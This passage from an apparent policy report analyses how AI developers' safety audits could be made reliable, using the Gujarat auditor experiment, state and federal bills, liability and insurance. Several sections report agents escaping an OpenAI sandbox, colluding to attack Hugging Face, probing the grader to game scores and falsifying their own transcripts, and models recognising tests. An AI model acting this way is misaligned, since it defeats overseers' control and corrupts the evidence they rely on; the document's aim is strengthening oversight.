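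The terms of outside review have improved somewhat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In an earlier pilot with four developers, none of the companies had the right to approve the industry-wide report (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026), although METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

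METR publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and another of its statements uninformative, so Gyges goes too far in dismissing these reviews. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. A developer with something serious to hide could refuse, or end the review when the questions became awkward, so voluntary reviews are least dependable for the developers that most need reviewing. Only a legal right of access would change that. Illinois's law gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, but only for auditing compliance.

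There are also few people who can do this work. METR needed two and a half full-time staff for one question at one company. Anthropic's August report covered four kinds of risk, so reviewing all of them as thoroughly would take about ten people for most of a quarter, and biology requires different expertise from automated research. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, Accenture and possibly others. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

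Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. METR published its opinion of the July 15 models sixteen weeks later, by which time Anthropic had released newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5. A finding about the quality of a developer's reasoning stays useful longer, because the developer may well use the same reasoning again.

The 2025 sabotage report partly addressed this problem by defining which future models its conclusion would cover, and METR checked that Opus 4.1 was one of them. The expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose could work similarly. At each release, someone inside the company could check for changes such as a large increase in training compute or a new way of training the model to reason, and call the reviewers back if there was one.

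## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

From 2028, Illinois law will require large AI developers to be audited, but each developer will still choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm again. Suppose two firms bid for the work. One offers to read records for three weeks and report whether staff followed the framework. The other offers to do the same and then spend three months attacking the filters and rerunning the sabotage tests. The thorough firm costs more, takes up more of the engineers' time, and is more likely to find something the developer would have to publish. A developer could therefore prefer the cheaper firm even if both the developer and the firm were honest.

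The cheaper firm, which audits process, also takes less risk. Its opinion could remain true even if the model later sabotaged research, whereas a firm that had reported a low sabotage rate could be proved wrong. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has good reason to sell process audits.

Some evidence from finance suggests that it matters who pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The paper's own study is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly varied who chose and paid the auditor.

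### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

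Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

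- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges' readings. It ranged from $700 per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

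The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges remeasured a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors beforehand or using the results to set anyone's pay.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
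| Colleges' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditor, only 7% of the auditors' particle readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

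Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behavior mainly where plants expected serious consequences.

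The pollution estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The experiment's two years were also too short to show whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

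### What a second team could remeasure at an AI company

The reform relied on a second team being able to take the same kind of sample from the same pipe. How closely anyone could copy this check for AI depends on what the auditor reports.

| Auditor's finding | What a second team could do |
|---|---|
| Staff ran the sabotage tests before each release | Choose a release at random, read the original logs and interview the testers |
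| The filter blocks 95% of known attacks | Send a sample of those attacks through the live product without warning |
| The model committed sabotage in 2 of 5,000 simulated tasks | Rerun a random sample of the tasks on a stored copy of the same version |
| The model has no disposition to sabotage research | Nothing that would settle the question |

Rerunning an auditor's tests with the same methods can expose made-up results, but not a method that gives wrong answers. The colleges that checked Gujarat's auditors had this limitation too, but it hardly mattered there because chemists understand how to measure particles in a chimney. It matters more for AI. If a model recognizes a sabotage test and behaves well because of it, the auditor and the second team would both get a clean result, and the auditor would earn an accuracy bonus under Gujarat's pay formula.

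Planting faults might help with this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person paid to monitor it reports the change. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varies enough on its own. For AI, an oversight body could give each audit firm a mix of ordinary models and a few that researchers had trained to hide an objective, then count how many of the trained ones the firm identified. With the developer's help, it could also switch off a filter in a copy of the product or remove a required approval from a set of records. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but a firm that missed most of them would have trouble defending its clean opinions.

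Random assignment would also need adjusting. Gujarat had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor might need months to learn how one of them works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where learning about a client is expensive. The auditor of a frontier developer could serve a fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the developer could not dismiss it.

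### The auditors Illinois asks for

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed lets the developer choose its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The lead auditor must sign a report that lists the people who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and explains the methods.

These clauses rule out the crudest forms of influence, but auditors still face pressure to keep their clients, because a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire another auditor next year. The act does not limit how long an auditor may serve, set a minimum fee, or require anyone to recheck a sample of the findings. Gujarat's original system had stricter rules on certification and rotation, and 29% of the readings still falsely showed compliance.

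Illinois may do better, because large audit firms have reputations to protect and the public will see a redacted report. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few well-known firms gives auditors better incentives, but note that recent American experience shows these incentives aren't always enough.

The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The clause does not expressly require those people to work on this audit, so a firm could meet the experience requirement as worded by having hired such experts before.

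Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, which cover matters such as planning, independence and gathering enough evidence. Those rules can make an AI audit more careful, but they don't cover how to test a model, so a firm that follows them closely will be most reliable when it checks records.

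Critics objected to the lack of standards while lawmakers were still considering the bill. In May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said that nothing in it would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audits, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended it to address who could be an auditor and what the audit should include. The trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, called the requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

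Supporters reply that the alternative is worse. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies now "grade their own homework". Others, including James and Chase Malackowski in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, argue that demand for audits has to come before a profession can form. The Malackowskis cofounded an AI assurance company and so would gain from such demand. They point out that the act creates no license, registry or disciplinary board, but see this as normal for a new technology. An insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical fires were common and no one could rely on manufacturers' assurances. The Chicago Board of Trade had earlier made grain easier to trade by defining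 grades and inspecting against them.

These examples partly support the critics. In the Malackowskis' own account, a profession forms after somebody finds a way to measure what it will inspect. Inspectors could look at grain and test whether a wire overheated, but there is still no such measurement for a model's dispositions. The critics' objection is therefore strong against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe. It is weaker against what Illinois requires, because an auditor doesn't need a national standard to tell whether a developer skipped its own tests.

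### Accountants or evaluators

Wisor expects that developers could hire the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They might instead hire members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organizations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI.

The accounting firms have the staff, the procedures and long experience of comparing a company's conduct with written controls. The Malackowskis note that the law requires this form of audit, and they expect the firms to hire technical experts without much trouble. It would be harder to fit what those experts know into an opinion that meets auditing standards. If the experts think the sabotage tests are weak but no standard supports that criticism, a cautious partner may leave it out.

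Specialist evaluators would be more likely to notice the weak tests, but they mostly test models and don't usually issue formal opinions on compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers. The act bars a financial interest, so an evaluator that works with a developer without payment may still qualify. The Malackowskis overstate the rule when they say it forbids these relationships. It's less clear whether a paid research contract would disqualify an evaluator, because the act doesn't define "financial interest".

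The best arrangement is probably a joint team in which accountants check the records and evaluators test the safeguards. The competence clause allows this, since it mentions contractors. But a joint audit is more expensive, and the developer would have to want it.

### Licenses, inspections and results

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to make auditors answer to someone besides the client. One is a public body that inspects their work, as the PCAOB does for financial auditors. Inspectors can find a careless audit without waiting for a disaster. But if they only read the auditor's files, their inspection is itself just a process audit, so an AI inspectorate would need the power to rerun tests and plant faults. The Illinois act doesn't create such a body.

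Another approach is to license the auditors, which several bills call independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would issue the licenses. CAISI could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). The rule against obsolete methods is a good idea because models learn to recognize old tests. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, 2026).

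The draft would also make verifiers immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited. Immunity might attract firms that would otherwise fear being ruined by one mistake. But it would also remove a reason to be careful, because verifiers could not be held liable as TÜV Rheinland was by a French court over PIP's breast implants. Keeping verifiers careful would then depend more on the threat of losing their license.

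In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two tiers. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would undergo annual compliance audits, and licensed verifiers would continually assess very large ones. A very large developer would have more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

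That is an adequacy review, and later events could prove it wrong much more easily than they could an opinion on compliance. But the developer would still hire the verifier, so the pressure to please the client would remain.

Some supporters expect competition to help. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under that proposal, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete over how to meet them. Policy Gradients argues that developers will avoid verifiers known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers would avoid slow and expensive ones, but the same preference went wrong in Gujarat, where competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the samples.

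Hadfield and Clark's design therefore depends heavily on the government judging verifiers by results. Fathom, an organization that supports the FRONTIER Act, likewise wants a verifier to lose its license when its work "does not hold up in the field". Judging by results could work for filters, which fail often enough for the government to compare one verifier's clients with another's, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose five developers each had a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that a good verifier would have prevented. There would be about a 60% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, in which case the government could not use results to distinguish a careless verifier from a careful one during that time.

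The government could use test results instead, but it would need tests it could trust. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the June draft, concedes that "the tests don't exist yet" and presents this as a reason to let private verifiers invent them quickly. Until better tests exist, officials deciding whether to renew a license may rely on the verifier's qualifications, procedures and files.

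None of the licensing plans is operating yet. Virginia has only commissioned a study. According to DLA Piper, the state's SB 384 directs officials to evaluate whether an IVO system is feasible. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797, also in Virginia, calls for recommendations on licensing. In California, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for verifiers, and AB 1405 creates an auditor registry.

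The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A month later, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

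| Proposal | Who would check the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No licensing or inspection body | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state registry, with standards from working groups | Law; auditors must register from 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Possibly a state licensing agency | Study under way; legislators may consider a bill in early 2027 |
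| Federal FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, which could revoke licenses | Introduced in July 2026; not yet on the House floor in mid-September |
| Regulatory markets | A government that licenses private regulators according to results | Academic proposal from 2023 |
| Inspection body modeled on the PCAOB | Inspectors who re-examine a sample of audits | Proposal |

Congress could bring the federal plan closer to the Gujarat reform without creating a new kind of regulator. The June draft would already let CAISI collect fees from large developers. If CAISI also used that money to pay the verifiers, assigned them to developers for fixed terms and had a second team recheck some of their findings, a developer could no longer get an easier audit by changing firms.

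## Incidents, liability and insurance as feedback from results

An independent auditor can still rely on a test that misses a danger, and a second team that reruns the test will miss it too. Sometimes nobody finds out until something goes wrong. Financial auditors learn from restatements which accounts they should not have approved. AI auditors could similarly learn from incidents, lawsuits and insurance claims, but only if somebody notices the event, works out the cause, and tells the people who decide what auditors check.

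| Channel | What triggers it | Who learns the details | How the lesson could reach auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | An event that meets a legal definition, or a voluntary disclosure | The developer, a state agency, and sometimes outside investigators | New tests aimed at the cause |
| Liability | Harm or a false statement that somebody sues over | The two sides and the court, and the public if there is a trial | Rulings on which precautions were reasonable |
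| Insurance | An application for cover, or a claim | The insurer | Premiums, and conditions for getting cover |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, a test environment without general internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the agents got out through a flaw in an internal software service and then broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

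OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them.

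According to KQED, OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the test answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference affects what an auditor should check next. Better protection for answer keys would address the problem OpenAI described, but METR's conclusion is also a reason to look for impossible tasks and for agents that spend their time studying the grader.

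The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small. This is a new problem for process audits because the system under test at OpenAI tampered with the evidence about itself, whereas at the breast implant maker PIP, staff hid evidence from the auditors. An auditor who samples an agent's logs now has to check whether the agent could have altered them.

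### Who had seen it coming

Several people had warned of the general danger. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that she had worked there on what happens when models become able to cheat their way through the infrastructure they use. In April, a researcher had asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed test system. It did so, then went beyond the request by finding a way onto the wider internet. OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model that got out of a sandbox and posted material online. OpenAI disclosed this the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack.

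OpenAI's framework covered part of the risk through its misalignment safeguards. Five months before the attack, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's disputed complaint that OpenAI had skipped those safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint was about a different model, so it didn't predict the break-in, but it did concern the right kind of safeguard.

No public framework or outside review seems to have described hundreds of agents organizing themselves through a shared service, which is what happened. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that parts of the incident had surprised even her. She called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

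A process audit would probably have helped little. OpenAI had said that it ran such tests in secure sandboxes under close monitoring, and an auditor could have confirmed that it had both. Yet Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it. Paying a team to break out of the sandbox and timing how long anyone took to notice would have been much more informative.

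### What the reporting law has produced

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force, and OpenAI apparently did not have to report the attack under it. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law and AI concluded that none of these applied.

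The fourth kind, which is closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. The institute thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. KQED says the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not falsified transcripts.

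California's law requires most incident reports only after someone has been hurt, so auditors can learn very little from them. The reports also don't go to auditors. Developers file them confidentially within 15 days with Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, that office sends its own report to lawmakers and the governor. The Illinois audit doesn't cover the act's section on incidents.

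Many people now want California to collect more information about serious incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say in their Carnegie report that the state must ensure it gets enough. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

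Aviation uses a lower threshold, and its analysts get many reports of events in which nobody was hurt. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report close calls in confidence to a NASA program, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. AI developers have no such protection, and if a company admits to close calls, a plaintiff may later cite them against it. METR's investigators write that a similar concern affected some judgment calls in drafting. They worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

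### From an incident to a better audit

Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a new review before the next annual one is due. After the attack, METR called for independent investigations of such events. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. It also wants them to try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

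METR's own investigation could not go that far, because OpenAI set the dates and the questions and excluded a later attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry, and its planned fixes. METR could therefore explain how the agents had behaved but not whether the fixes would work. OpenAI did widen METR's access twice after METR raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, and the planned two days became six.

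An auditor could still make good use of the results. The attack suggests at least three checks that hardly anyone would have put in a framework beforehand: whether agents in separate sandboxes can communicate, whether they can falsify their transcripts, and whether the test includes impossible tasks. All three are tests of systems, which an outside team could repeat at another developer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

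State officials responded to the attack within weeks. A group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Alabama opened an investigation later that month. California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means endangering or obstructing the community at large.

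*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

An outcome led to the suit, but much of the argument is about process. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its monitoring. None of this has been proved. If the case goes to trial, the state's lawyers will in effect carry out a compliance review, and they will be able to question employees under oath, a power no auditor in Illinois will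 have.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the reporting law never produced. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the events were or how many tests OpenAI ran, details the state says the company refused to provide. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. So even subpoenas can be slow to produce evidence, and a settlement could keep the best evidence from auditors.

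California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (DLA Piper, 2025), which makes lawsuits easier for private plaintiffs. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Economists' models predict that the threat of lawsuits makes people more careful, but the evidence is mixed. The best evidence comes from medicine, where some US states have limited the damages injured patients can recover. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states adopted these limits. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) found no such deterioration, but they found signs that care improved when courts began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. If Frakes and Jena are right, the standard a court applies may matter more than the size of the award.

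### Whether a passed audit protects a defendant

In an American negligence case, following a standard is usually evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry could be careless. By the same logic, an AI developer that passed an audit of its own framework could still lose if the framework was plainly inadequate.

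An audit can also hurt the defendant. If the auditor warned that nobody was reading the monitoring alerts, and the company did nothing, the report becomes strong evidence for the plaintiff. This gives companies a reason to fix the problems auditors find, but also to hire auditors who won't put them in writing.

Some lawmakers have wanted audits to give developers more legal protection. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, private bodies would have certified models. According to the California Legislature's digest, a certificate would have created a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", though plaintiffs could still have tried to rebut the presumption.

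The proposal sensibly aimed to give developers a reason to submit to outside checks. But if the certificate rested on a process audit, a developer with weak procedures could earn the presumption by following them, and an injured person would have to overcome it by showing that the procedures were weak. Courts would correct bad audits less often, just as more companies came to rely on them. The presumption would be easier to defend if it covered only what the certifier had tested. For example, a developer whose filter had passed a test against known attacks might get the presumption in a case about such an attack, but not in one about sabotage.

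### Damages larger than the company

Liability works poorly for disasters that cost more than the defendant owns. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. The California utility PG&E, for example, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. An AI catastrophe could cost far more, or leave no working courts to hear the claims.

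In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also created an uninsurable risk. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to make the company pay. Courts would collect for that risk beforehand because nobody could collect after such a disaster.

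Suppose a way of testing models carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A company that could pay at most $50 billion has an expected liability of only $5 million a year, so liability provides $95 million a year too little deterrence. If the same way of testing also leads to a smaller lawsuit every two years, the court would add about $190 million to each award to make up the difference.

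The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the case Weil had in mind. The harm was limited, but similar agents could have attacked a hospital or a power grid. His approach would reward a developer for precautions that prevent both small and large harms, and charge the developer little extra for an accident unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to establish. If the true chance is one in a million, the right addition is less than $2 million, and a jury would have to choose between such figures using the same poor evidence about models that auditors have. Weil can fairly reply that the law now effectively treats the chance as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

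Existing doctrine is also an obstacle to Weil's scheme. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a victim lost $2 million, $190 million in punitive damages would be 95 times the compensation. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The scheme would probably need legislation, and perhaps a different legal form, such as a fine paid to the state.

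### What insurers could add

An insurer has a reason to care whether an audit is any good, because it pays if the audit was wrong. Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover, and the insurer sees a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer has to charge at least $6 million a year. If better sandboxes would halve the chance of a claim, it can offer the developer up to $3 million a year off for installing them. An insurer that loses money on companies approved by a careless auditor can also stop accepting that auditor's reports, which would be the most direct way for results to affect auditing.

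But the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If the limit is $300 million, a trillion-dollar disaster would cost it the same as a $300 million accident. It therefore has no financial reason to ask for precautions that matter only in the worst cases.

Insurers have also been trying to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. One worry is that a single flaw in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once, so spreading the risk over many customers would not help.

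A company can lower its insurance premium by reducing its risk, but it has no such incentive when the insurer excludes that risk from cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. Two contributors to their paper work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit from such a requirement.

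In 2025, AIUC published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that businesses use, such as ones that answer customers' calls. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the company's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent itself at least every three months. Certified companies can then get insurance for losses the agent causes.

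A certificate that combines a process audit, repeated property tests and insurance is better designed than most. This combination suits ordinary failures, such as an agent inventing a refund policy, because they happen often enough for an insurer to learn what they cost. It is much less useful for assessing a frontier model's dispositions when the developer uses the model in its own research. There is no public data yet on whether certified agents cause smaller losses than others.

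Evidence from older kinds of insurance is mixed on whether insurance reduces risk. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks at places such as gas stations. Michigan had used a state fund to clean up leaks, then ended the fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that wider car insurance cover led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often do little to reduce their customers' risks.

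The fuel tanks were easier to insure than AI because there were thousands of them, leaks were common, and an insurer could ask about their age and construction. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and no history of catastrophes, so an insurer would have to set its price by asking about procedures, much as an auditor does.

### How long it would take to tell good audits from bad ones

All three channels depend on having enough events to learn from. Suppose developers that pass an audit have 0.05 serious incidents a year, or one every 20 years, and developers that fail have twice as many. The audit would then be very informative. To show that it was, researchers would count incidents in both groups, and the number of years they need for each group is about

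(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.10) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 470

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is in developer-years, so watching five developers for two years counts as ten developer-years.

| Events counted | Yearly rate, passed and failed | Developer-years needed per group | Time with five developers in each group |
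|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 0.05 and 0.10 | About 470 | 94 years |
| Lesser events, 100 times as frequent | 5 and 10 | About 5 | About 1 year |

About 70 serious incidents would have occurred by the end of the longer study. Nobody would wait for that many before changing the audits, so serious incidents can't be the main way to find out whether audits work.

Less serious events look far more promising, but the five-year figure assumes that events are independent, and one flaw can cause many. If events came in batches of ten, researchers would need about 47 developer-years per group, or more than nine years with five developers in each group. They would also have to agree on how to count events, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one event or 700.

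Reporting causes more trouble, because a developer with good monitoring finds more of its own failures and would look worse than one that never checked for them. Factories also look worse when they begin to measure their pollution honestly. For a fair comparison, outsiders would have to check how well each developer detects events, perhaps by planting some.

### Whether small events predict large ones

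Counting lesser events is useful only if they are related to catastrophes. Safety managers have long assumed that they are. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones.

Minor incidents are often a poor guide to the risk of major accidents. Esso counted injuries that made people miss work, and its good record did not measure the risk of an explosion at Longford. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared US airlines and found that those with more nonfatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates. If anything, their death rates were lower, possibly because careful airlines report more incidents.

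Linda Bellamy (2015) studied about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that smaller accidents shared causes with larger ones when both involved the same hazard. A company could learn about the causes of fatal falls by studying falls from ladders, but it couldn't learn about the causes of explosions that way.

For AI, this suggests counting events that share a mechanism with the disaster people fear. Examples include an agent trying to leave its sandbox, switching off a monitor or using credentials it shouldn't have, all of which could be catastrophic on a larger scale. Wrong answers and rude replies would be easier to count but would predict little. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control are the right sort of event. If every large developer counted such events in the same way, researchers might be able to compare developers within a few years.

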